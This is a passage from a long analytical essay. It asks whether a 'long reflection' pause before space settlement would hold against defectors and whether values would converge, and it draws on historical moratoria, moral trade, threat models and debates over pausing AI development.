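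How much defectors stood to gain explains more. Foam makers saved some money on an ingredient, and whalers kept a declining industry alive. In both cases, the world could tolerate some cheating while pressing the cheaters to reduce it. A government that feared falling behind in nuclear or biological weapons had a much stronger motive to cheat. Even the careful biologists of the 1970s began to cut corners once they were racing to produce insulin.

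In several cases, substitutes reduced what defectors stood to gain. Other chemicals could make foam, other oils could replace whale oil, and underground explosions could provide much of the information that weapons designers wanted. Rodriguez similarly argues that people could keep finding new uses for existing AI models while developers stopped building stronger ones. A long reflection could offer narrower AI tools and the resources of the solar system, but these would not satisfy someone who wants as much of the galaxy as possible.

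The most important condition may be that the pause can survive a violation. The whaling ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the norm against editing babies all continued after somebody violated them. Each defector did limited harm, and the others had time to respond. If one violation had defeated the purpose of each arrangement, only the DNA pause would have succeeded.

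### How far the comparison goes

The seven pauses lasted about 330 years in total, most of which was Japan's seclusion. A 10,000-year pause would have only an even chance of lasting if the yearly risk of failure were one in 14,000. Being 95 per cent confident from the record alone that the risk was that low would take roughly 43,000 years of similar pauses without a single failure. The historical record is therefore too short to show that any arrangement is safe enough, although it can show that a particular one is fragile.

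Hindsight can also bias the choice of cases. People remember pauses that ended in a scandal, a treaty or a war better than uneventful ones, and leaving out the uneventful ones makes defection look more common than it is. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, has kept countries from pressing rival claims to a continent since 1961, much as a ban on claiming stars would need to do. But the Antarctic interior is a harsh place to live, and few companies have wanted to mine it. People may also have avoided proposing pauses where the temptation to defect was strongest, which would make the record look too reassuring.

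None of these defectors stood to gain nearly as much as a defector in space would, and none could make its advantage permanent. The United States responded to the Soviet tests within two weeks, and Chinese officials could inspect the foam factories whenever they chose. But a defector who settled the galaxy first might leave the others with nothing to bargain for and no way to respond.

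## Whether reflection would bring values together

Unlike the biologists of 1974, people in a long reflection could not check their conclusions by experiment. If they agreed anyway, a completed pause would end with nearly everyone wanting the same sort of future. Otherwise, it would end in a negotiation or a fight, and groups that expected to do badly might leave the pause early.

### The hope of agreement

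In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill said he hoped that, if some moral view is correct, extremely well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that a correct view exists.

Ord relies more on history, arguing in the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* from three thousand years of moral progress that if people remove the traps and give the process long enough, "we should get there". The fact that many moral disagreements are partly about facts also makes agreement more likely. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a long reflection would give them time to find out who was right.

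People could all support a long reflection without ever agreeing on its result, so hoping for their support is weaker than hoping their values will converge. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that the long reflection could itself be a "convergent goal", which people with different values could all support. But a Christian and an atheist might both welcome ten thousand years of discussion because each expects to win, and one of them might stop supporting it after discovering that they were losing.

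### What agreement would require

MacAskill now doubts that most people would converge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher there, ask whether there would be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence" under reasonably good conditions. Most people with power would have to reach the same, correct view of what makes a future good and want to act on it.

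The motive has to be a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who gives to the poor because she cares about them may not have this desire. If she learned that another use of her money would do more good, she might still give to the poor.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one, so near-agreement would not be enough. A civilisation might get almost everything right and still lose most of the achievable value by, for example, misjudging which digital minds can suffer. This premise matters a great deal to their argument because if many different futures were nearly as good as the best one, people could go on disagreeing without losing much.

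Some readers of early drafts were so confident of convergence that they expected even a global dictator to have a good chance of producing a great future, since the dictator would work out what was best and then want to do it. If those readers are right, defectors are much less dangerous than they seem. Whoever broke the pause could reflect afterwards and reach the same answer as everyone else, provided they hadn't already done something irreversible.

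### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, and someone who thinks a good life means getting what one wants will both build hospitals. They agree today partly because neither can get much of what they ultimately want. With far more advanced technology, the hedonist might prefer a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any desires left, which the other might find nearly worthless.

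People also conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it began with political pressure. A good reflection would try to reduce such pressure, and some of today's agreement might disappear as a result.

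People have done very little reflecting so far, so their views may still move much further apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) shows that if people's views wander randomly and independently, the expected distance between any two people's views grows with the square root of time. On average, they would be ten times as far apart after 10,000 years as after 100.

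This picture assumes that nothing pulls people back together, which is the point in dispute. Even a weak pull would make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community starts at the truth and its views shift at random by about one unit each generation. After 500 generations, they would typically be some 22 units from the truth. If good arguments also closed 1 per cent of the gap between its views and the truth each generation, its views would typically stay within about seven units of the truth, however long the pause lasted. If arguments closed 10 per cent of the gap, the distance would be about two units, though even that might be too far for a narrow target.

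People who talk constantly might also keep similar values just by copying one another. That would prevent conflict, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect technology to make divergence much worse. Some people might remain human while others redesigned their bodies or copied their minds into computers and then altered the copies. They might all rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. The selective pause Ord describes would prevent much of this, because it would delay superintelligence and the redesign of human biology. But it would also delay any help superintelligent advisers might give in finding mistakes.

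Even without new technology, two people could use the same method and reach very different conclusions. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks whether somebody trying to work out ethics should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Whatever they read first will affect how they understand the rest.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have changed enormously, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. But people today learned their values from the societies that these changes produced, so they would probably see the changes as progress whether or not they were. A note in MacAskill's collection illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which everyone on a beach at sunset sees the sun's reflection as a line across the water pointing straight at them.

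The causes of the trend may not last either. Liberal values might have spread because the countries that industrialised first happened to hold them, because these values suit industrial economies, or because international trade rewards conformity. None of these causes would reliably keep improving people's values for another 10,000 years.

It isn't clear that values are converging now. MacAskill cites Jackson and Medvedev (2024), who found that over about 40 years, acceptance of things like divorce and homosexuality rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. MacAskill warns that he and Moorhouse haven't checked the study, and that it is hard to decide which values to measure.

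Much past progress also depended on victims who could speak for themselves. Workers, women and enslaved people protested, organised and went on strike. People kill some 200 million chickens every day, and chickens can't do any of this. Neither can people who don't yet exist. Engineers might one day design digital minds that enjoy serving others and never complain. The people taking part in a long reflection would have to make many decisions about such beings without one of the main forces behind earlier progress.

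All this counts heavily against expecting complete agreement, but less against the modest claim that reflection would improve on the present. One commenter on Dai's post suggests that any decent process should lead people to reject slavery and avoid joining cults, but that it may not matter exactly how libertarian its conclusions are.

### With and without a moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that convergence looks unlikely whether or not there is a moral truth to find. If moral realists are right that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, people have something to converge on, but it might be very strange and far from anything they want. Reflection could then bring people's beliefs together without changing what they do.

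Some philosophers, known as internalists, think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn which acts are wrong, as someone might avoid a lecture on how much they owe to charity. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it. People might then accept the moral truth and ignore it, just as many already believe they should give more to charity and don't.

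A person might reject a conclusion now even if a superintelligent adviser knew they would accept it after a million years of thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the adviser's task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. A long pause has an advantage here, because a society could get used to a strange idea over many generations.

If there is no independent moral truth, the problem of motivation becomes much smaller. On one common version of anti-realism, what is right for a person depends on what that person would want after reflecting in the way they think best. But different people then have little reason to reach the same values. Even two people who both became utilitarians and wanted as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which physical systems can be happy, which experiences are best and how to produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse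 and MacAskill compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

They would also have to agree on how to reflect. One might trust strong intuitions, while the other might give them up for a simpler theory. A commenter on Dai's post thinks people have values for familiar situations and make up the rest as they go, so there is no complete set of values to discover.

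Some anti-realists expect that, after reflecting, they would want other people to get what they want too. MacAskill accepts that this desire would help, but he compares the expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

The anti-realist half of the argument seems to give more reason to doubt exact agreement than to despair. People who can't agree on the best use of a galaxy may still be content if different galaxies are used in quite different ways. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who needs only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid anything repugnant. A reader there objects that people who aim at a narrow target will probably miss it anyway, and should concentrate on improving on today's conditions. On that view, a long reflection could be worthwhile even if it never produced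 a final answer.

### Good lives that exclude one another

Stocker raises a similar doubt, drawing on Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that genuine values can conflict. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, he says that classical and Christian values have both shaped Western culture and both seem plainly good, yet people have failed to reconcile them in two thousand years. He adds that nobody has built a state on the classical ideal without systematically violating Christian morality. Even within the classical world, Athens valued broad political participation, while Sparta valued discipline and compulsory military service.

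Most traditions might share something like the Golden Rule, but Stocker replies that this is the kind of thing people teach five-year-olds. A long reflection would have to find the best way to organise society, which is much harder than finding a rule that nobody minds. He thinks that if several good ways to live exclude one another, reasonable people will keep preferring different ones. He would therefore discount the value of a long reflection by the chance that Berlin's "unifying monistic pattern" doesn't exist.

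Berlin's view that some values can't be reconciled seems at least as plausible as the hope of a single answer, although two thousand years of failure to reconcile them doesn't prove that it's impossible. But the conflict between values is worst when everyone has to live in the same state. Athens and Sparta both existed, though they fought a long war, and a galaxy has room for many societies of each kind.

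Space solves the problem only if people can tolerate what others do far away. Someone who prefers Athenian politics may not mind a distant Sparta that prefers military discipline. But Sparta depended on a large population of serfs whom it treated brutally, and someone who cared about those serfs would be just as troubled if they lived in another galaxy.

### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence, in which a minority comes to hold the right view and bargains with everyone else. That minority might be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

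People with different values might bargain through what Ord calls moral trade, in which each gives up what matters less to them. For example, if Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose most people want a future like the present but without poverty, disease and cruelty, while a few utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take the other galaxies within reach, of which there are about four billion. Each group would get almost everything it wanted.

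MacAskill suggested a version of this in 2018, in a passage that MichaelA reproduces. People could divide the universe into ten billion parts, one for each person, and then trade. He guessed that each person might receive a thousand galaxies, but only 4.1 billion galaxies are within reach, so each would get about two-fifths of a galaxy, or some 40 billion stars. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but worried that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might not arrive at it.

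Groups can also use the same resources to satisfy different values. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Trade works much less well between groups that value every extra galaxy as much as the last. If two of them want very specific and different things, neither can give up a galaxy without losing a lot of what it values. Groups that look similar may even find it harder to trade than groups that look different. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

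How often this happens depends on what very rich people want. Once they have satisfied their ordinary desires, they might spend nearly everything else on doing good, or they might want endless copies of themselves. Present evidence is not very encouraging, since billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited aims as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would then make up only about 1 per cent of the people competing for most of the universe, and even they might disagree with one another.

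### How extortion could undo the gains

Groups that can bargain can also threaten each other. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She could agree to treat animals better if he paid her, but she could also threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he did. If he pays, she can spend his resources on things he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

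People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people who threaten them, even if nobody carried a threat out. A long reflection might make such threats easier, since every group would learn from centuries of public moral debate what the others could not bear.

Threats that people do carry out could be worse still. In his notes, MacAskill considers a future in which carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources. If the harm counts only as much as the good those resources could have done, the future loses two percentage points of its value. If the harm counts 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. The table extends this calculation, taking a future with no such threats as 100 per cent.

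| Weight of harm relative to good | 1% of resources used on threats | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 10 times | 89% | 45% | −10% |
| 100 times | −1% | −405% | −910% |

MacAskill estimates that, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. If it counts ten times as much, people could cancel the whole value of the future by using about 9 per cent of its resources to carry out threats.

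On some views, there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, and extra good can't make up for harm. Threats are especially dangerous on these views, because a civilisation that had reached the upper limit could do nothing to offset them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably produce a mostly great future on every type of view they consider except those with unlimited aims.

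They don't know how to prevent threats. Courts already punish blackmail and can cancel contracts signed under duress, but it is legal to ask someone for money by saying that a refusal would make you sad. They doubt that rival groups would easily agree on where to draw the line, or keep to it. They also admit that they haven't studied the subject closely, and researchers publish little about it because discussing threats may encourage them.

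A long reflection would create another opportunity for extortion, because any group with a suitable ship could demand a larger share in return for not launching it.

### Other obstacles to trade

Trade can also fail because too few people take part. If a handful of rulers hold all the power, there may be no one among them to bargain for the right view. This is a serious drawback of strong enforcement. Two governments might guard a pause more effectively than 50, but they would probably also have the most influence over what happened at the end.

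Under majority rule, the majority may ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. People might also vote to show loyalty to their group instead of voting for what they think is right.

Extinction, catchy but false ideas, unplanned competition or an early lock-in could also stop people from carrying out a bargain that they all wanted.

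### Leaving before the verdict

Disagreement gives people a reason to defect even if they aren't greedy. In the earlier model of the decision to break a pause, a completed pause was worth 100 to an actor, going first was worth 80, and losing the race was worth 10. The value of 100 holds only if the actor likes the result of the reflection. Suppose the reflection ends in one verdict for the whole galaxy, worth 100 to groups whose view wins and 10 to the rest. A group with an even chance of winning would value a completed pause at only 55, less than the 80 it would get by going first. If nobody could stop the group, it would break the pause at once, even if it were certain that everyone else would wait.

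A group would need at least a 78 per cent chance of winning to prefer waiting, and two rival groups can't both have that chance. The table compares a single verdict with a promise of shares when there are 20 groups. It assumes that a group with modest wants would value a guaranteed share at 90.

| What the group expects at the end | Value of waiting | Chance of being stopped that would deter it from leaving |
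|---|---|---|
| Its view is certain to win | 100 | None needed |
| Its view has an even chance of winning | 55 | 31% |
| Its view has a one in 20 chance of winning | 14.5 | 82% |
| A guaranteed twentieth, for a group with modest wants | 90 | None needed |
| A guaranteed twentieth, for a group with unlimited aims | 14.5 | 82% |

Promising each group a share of the galaxies removes the temptation to defect for groups with modest wants. The promise alone does not reduce that temptation for a group that values every galaxy equally, because such a group values a guaranteed twentieth of the galaxies no more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting them all.

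If only one of the 20 groups had unlimited aims, trade might satisfy it too. The other 19 could each keep a few galaxies and give it the rest in exchange for things it cared less about, such as resources close to Earth. But if five of the groups had unlimited aims, each of the five could expect only about a fifth of the total. In the model, others would then need a 65 per cent chance of stopping each of them.

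Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a similar case, in which someone who expects others never to share their values is tempted to gain as much power as possible. They answer that an ordinary person with a billionth of the world's power could increase that share a hundredfold and still make very little difference to the future. Such a person would do better to act as if people could converge, since the future would be worth much more if they could. But the two note that this may not hold for anyone who can increase their power enormously, and a defector with a fleet of starships could do that.

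A longer pause probably makes early exit more tempting, perhaps more because people learn about their own prospects than because their views drift apart. Random drift is slow, and a shared debate could limit it. At the beginning, nobody knows which view will win or what they themselves will believe after reflecting. MacAskill compares this to a veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing rules before knowing one's own place in society. He suggests that people might accept a shared process much more readily then than after reflecting.

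Centuries into the reflection, a group could see its support decline. If its chance of winning fell from 50 to 5 per cent, it would take an 82 per cent chance of being stopped to deter it from leaving, up from 31 per cent. This problem would remain even if values were converging. As more people agreed, fewer would have a reason to defect, but the last dissenters would have the strongest reason, and a single group with a ship would be enough to break the pause.

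Shifts in wealth could have a similar effect. Groups that care about the distant future may save more than others. If one group's wealth grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster than another's, the ratio of its wealth to the other's would grow about 2.7-fold in 1,000 years and about 22,000-fold in 10,000. The group falling behind would have good reason to leave while it could still afford a ship.

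People would therefore do best to promise shares early, before they knew who was winning. Bargaining might also be easier then. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people's wants may become harder to satisfy once they are extremely rich. But an early promise would settle part of the question before the reflection began, and groups might split in two to claim two shares.

No share would satisfy people who consider another group's plans for its galaxies an atrocity. The promise would need to include limits on how anyone could treat the beings in their territory, and people would have to agree on at least those limits before they divided anything.

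## When a failed pause is worse than none

A long reflection that would probably fail could still be worth attempting if failure left people no worse off than not trying. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker writes that any estimate of its expected value must include the chance that a selfish actor breaks it. The estimate also needs a value for the world after the breach, which might be better or worse than a world that never paused. Most of the detailed work on this concerns AI, because people have been calling for AI pauses for several years, but many of the arguments also apply to space.

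### How a broken pause could do harm

A pause restrains people who keep their promises. The group that breaks it probably cared less than most about waiting, and it gets a head start on those that cared more. Suppose 20 groups could settle the galaxy, of which two would build something valuable and 18 something worthless. If all 20 leave at the same time and take equal shares, a tenth of the galaxy is used well. If the two careful groups keep to a pause while one of the other 18 breaks it and takes the whole galaxy, none of it is used well.

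Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, used similar reasoning about AI. She expected that if Western countries paused, their least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories elsewhere, often working remotely. She also expected illegal laboratories to use computers abroad to avoid detection, and governments outside the pause to invest heavily to get ahead while they could.

She also worried about the stored-up capability, called an overhang, that a pause could create. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If developers stopped training stronger models while chips kept improving at that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. When the pause ended, developers could make several years' progress in one jump, with little chance to find mistakes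 in weaker systems first.

A selective pause on space settlement would let a large unused capacity for settlement build up while the rest of the economy kept growing. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be about 20,000 times as large after 500 years. Without a pause, the first settlers might leave in slow ships, and others could see how their settlements turned out and overtake them if necessary. After a 500-year pause, the first ship to leave might travel so close to the highest practical speed that nobody could catch it. A broad pause would build up less of this capacity because growth would stop too. This is one of the few ways in which a broad pause might do less harm than a selective one if it failed.

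A breach can also make later agreements harder. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists 14 ways in which an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If the pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If nobody heeds calls for a pause and no disaster follows, the people who made them lose credibility. Countries that have signed an agreement may cheat or accuse one another of cheating, which could lead to conflict.

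The worst breach of a pause might come from its enforcers. They would know where everyone's ships were and how to stop them, so they could leave and prevent anyone from following. An outside group that captured the inspectorate could do the same. If nobody had attempted a pause, this system for tracking and stopping ships might not exist, and a group that wanted the whole galaxy would have to race the others for it.

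### How a broken pause could still help

People would keep what they had learned before the breach, but this would make up for the defector's head start only if they could still reach enough of the universe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the galaxies would go well without a pause, and that after 300 years of reflection, the groups that had waited would use 30 per cent of their galaxies well. Then a defector leaves and wastes everything it takes. If the others can still reach half of the galaxies, 15 per cent of the total goes well, which is better than with no pause. If they can reach only a tenth, 3 per cent goes well, which is worse. With these numbers, the failed pause is better than no pause as long as the others can still reach more than a third of the galaxies.

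A breach may be easier to recover from if it comes early, while ships are still slow enough to overtake, but people would have learned less by then.

A defector who has lived through three centuries of debate about how to treat digital minds may also treat them better than one who left before most people had thought about the subject, though the later defector might know that mistreating them is wrong and not care.

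Norms can also outlast a breach. The nuclear test moratorium broke down in 1961, but the same governments agreed on a narrower ban two years later. If somebody broke a ban on leaving the solar system, people might still keep a rule against weapons on probes or slavery in new settlements. Bostrom accepts that even failed campaigns for an AI pause could do some good, because governments might fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

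Having paused once might make a second pause easier, but this depends on how people remember the first. A commenter under *Doing something once is in general extremely helpful for doing it later* compares pausing to the measures against COVID. People are more willing to repeat a measure if they agree that it was effective and fair, and that its benefits exceeded its costs. A pause that one group secretly ignored would seem unfair, even if the others had learned a lot from it.

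### A break-even rule

The rule below combines these possibilities. It and its numbers are illustrations, and none of the writers on the long reflection proposed them.

Measure the value of the future on a scale where 100 is the best feasible future and 0 is a worthless one. Let *VC* be the value of a completed pause, *VF* the value of a failed one and *VN* the value of no pause. If *p* is the chance of completing the pause, an attempt has an expected value of *p* × *VC* + (1 − *p*) × *VF*. As long as a completed pause is better than a failed one, the attempt is worth making if

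*p* > (*VN* − *VF*) / (*VC* − *VF*).

The fraction is how much worse a failed pause is than no pause, divided by how much better a successful pause is than a failed one.

Suppose that not pausing is worth 10 and a completed pause is worth 50. If a failed pause is worth 5, an attempt needs more than an 11 per cent chance of completion to be better than not pausing. If a failed pause is worth nothing, it needs more than 20 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes when the value of not pausing stays at 10.

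| Value of a failed pause | Completed pause worth 50 | Completed pause worth 20 | Completed pause worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Any chance | Any chance | Any chance |
| 8 | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 11% | 33% | 71% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 83% |
| −10 | 33% | 67% | 91% |

If a failed pause is at least as good as none, even a tiny chance of completing a pause justifies the attempt. If a failed pause is worse, the chance needed depends heavily on what people would gain by completing one. If their values barely converge and they bargain badly, a completed pause might be worth only 12. An attempt would then need a 71 per cent chance of completion if a failed pause were worth 5. To have that chance over 10,000 years, a pause could face a risk of breach of at most about one in 30,000 a year. If an 11 per cent chance were enough, the risk could be as high as about one in 4,600 a year.

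Each country would make the calculation with its own values. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* (2026) argues that pausing AI is rational only for a country that is confident its rival's chance of defecting is very close to zero, and that no country can work out that chance in time to act on it. The near-zero threshold is too strict as a general rule, but it may be nearly right for a country that is doing well without a pause. If the country values no pause at 45, a completed pause at 50 and betrayal at 0, it needs to be 90 per cent confident that the pause will hold. An attempt could therefore be worthwhile for the world as a whole, and the countries whose participation mattered most might still refuse to join.

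### Adding the permanent pause

The rule leaves out the danger that a pause never ends. Suppose a permanent pause is worth 0, because people would never use most of what they could have reached. A completed pause is still worth 50, a failed one 5, and no pause 10.

| Chance of a completed pause | Chance of a failed pause | Chance of a permanent pause | Expected value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
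| 20% | 60% | 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 |

The first attempt is better than no pause and the second is worse, even though a defector is equally likely to break either. A value of 0 may be too low for a society that lives well around one star forever.

These numbers also give a rough test for stronger enforcement, which prevents some failures but may make some pauses permanent. A failed pause is worth 5 and a completed one 50, so stronger enforcement is an improvement if more than a tenth of the pauses it saves from failure are eventually completed. If a permanent pause meant living under a cruel world government and was worth −20, that share would have to be more than about 36 per cent.

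Short pauses can become permanent too. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government shut the country's seven oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months, but none of them restarted.

Bostrom describes two ways an AI pause could become indefinite without anybody choosing that. People may intend to end the pause but keep deciding to wait a little longer, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer a delay of a few decades, and their successors may later make the same choice for the same reason. He thinks competition would probably prevent an indefinite pause unless one actor or international body controlled the timing, and a long reflection might need that kind of control.

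### What the 5–10 per cent estimate supports

The value of 10 for a world without a pause is the top of a published range. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought. He had put it below 1 per cent in *What We Owe the Future*, raised it to nearly 10 after considering some of the essay's arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after studying them in more depth.

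In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call this quantity Flourishing and distinguish it from Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of almost no value this century. The value of the whole future is the product of the two. With Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century, for example, that product would be about 4 to 8 per cent.

The estimate supports the claim that people could do much better than they probably will. If it is roughly right, a value of 50 for a completed pause is within the range of what is possible, and even a small chance of such an improvement could be worth a lot.

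But it gives no reason to think that a long reflection would produce the improvement. Someone could accept the estimate, doubt that centuries of debate would change many minds, and value a completed pause at 12. The estimate is also an average over every possible future in which humanity survives, including those with a pause, so it is not quite an estimate of a world without one and has no direct bearing on what a defector would do.

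Very different possibilities can also have the same average. A value of 7.5 could mean that nearly every future is mediocre, or that about one in 13 is superb and the rest are worth almost nothing. Even if the percentage is low, people living after a failed pause might have good lives by any ordinary standard. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse suggests that even today's world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

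MacAskill's change of mind is also a reason not to rely on the exact number. If no pause were worth 1 and a failed pause 0.5, the threshold would fall from 11 to about 1 per cent, because people would have little to lose.

His other work suggests that refusing to pause may leave more options open than the rule implies. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another Forethought essay, he estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century. If so, much of the future would still be undecided in 2100, and people who had not paused by then might get another chance to do so. That would make not pausing now more valuable and so raise the threshold for attempting a pause.

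### How rivalry affects caution

A broken pause could turn into a race in which nobody takes the time to choose well. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race between teams trying to create the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If that team's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

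Armstrong and colleagues then calculate how much safety the teams choose when none can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The table uses the paper's formulas with *μ* set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
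|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A broken pause could make all of these conditions worse. Betrayal would increase enmity, and weaker groups might have used the pause to catch up, adding more competitors. Inspectors might have told everyone how capable the others were. In the model, going from two moderately hostile teams that know nothing to five very hostile ones that know everything raises the chance of disaster from zero to 83 per cent.

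A long pause might also reduce *μ*. If every group has centuries to master the same technology, their skills will differ less, and the winner may be whoever skimps most on safety. With two very hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, halving *μ* to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

Inspections could reassure frightened groups, and the result about information may not count against them. The model concerns knowledge of how capable each team is, while inspectors mainly need to know whether anyone is preparing to leave. They could report that nobody had fuelled a ship without publishing how fast each ship could fly. Even in the model, more openness is sometimes safer. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer if each knows both capabilities than if it knows only its own.

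The model may be too optimistic about a race for the galaxy. Every team in it wants to avoid a disaster, but a group that filled the galaxy with something worthless might like the result and see no reason to be careful. Even groups that fear a disaster may accept more risk than is good for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should.

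### The 2023 debate over pausing AI

Belrose wrote her essay for a debate among effective altruists in September 2023, six months after the open letter that called for a pause. She distinguished the pause people would impose if they could do it by magic from the one real governments would probably adopt. She thought the real one would leave out important countries and let chips keep improving. A small mistake in carrying it out could then create an overhang whose harm outweighed the benefit of the extra safety research. In terms of the break-even rule, she expected a failed pause to be worse than no pause.

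She opposed even a successful global pause, which she thought would not be much better than a failed one, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely. When a commenter under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* defended a temporary national pause as a step towards stronger international rules, she asked what would happen if those rules never came, and whether the result would be worse than no pause.

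Her other main argument was that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would confine them to GPT-4 and weaker models. She thought the field had achieved little in the years before 2020, when researchers had no general systems to study and relied mostly on theory and small experiments.

Nobody can check most of her predictions, because the pause never happened. Her doubts about pausing that early have held up fairly well, and Amodei now shares them. Her complaint that proposals ignored hardware is less true now. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would also restrict chips and research into better ones, although that requires more of the enforcement she feared.

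The disagreement depends heavily on what people expect without a pause. Belrose thought developers were making good progress on safety and that AI would improve gradually by default, and so saw little benefit in a pause. Someone who thinks the first serious mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone would value the outcome without a pause at close to zero and consider almost any delay a gain.

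### Bostrom on when to pause

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks the narrower question of when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing and disease. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 per cent.

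Waiting makes sense if it reduces that chance quickly enough. In his simplest model of timing, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is just under four years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should not wait, because too many would die before the delay did much good.

In more detailed versions, Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

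On these assumptions, people alive today would gain nothing from a pause of thousands of years, because they would all die during it. But this doesn't settle whether a long reflection is worthwhile, since its supporters care mostly about future generations. Bostrom explains at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set the interests of future generations aside for possible later work. In a comment under that post, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

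Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but a reader could easily take "swift to harbor" as advice to hurry. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

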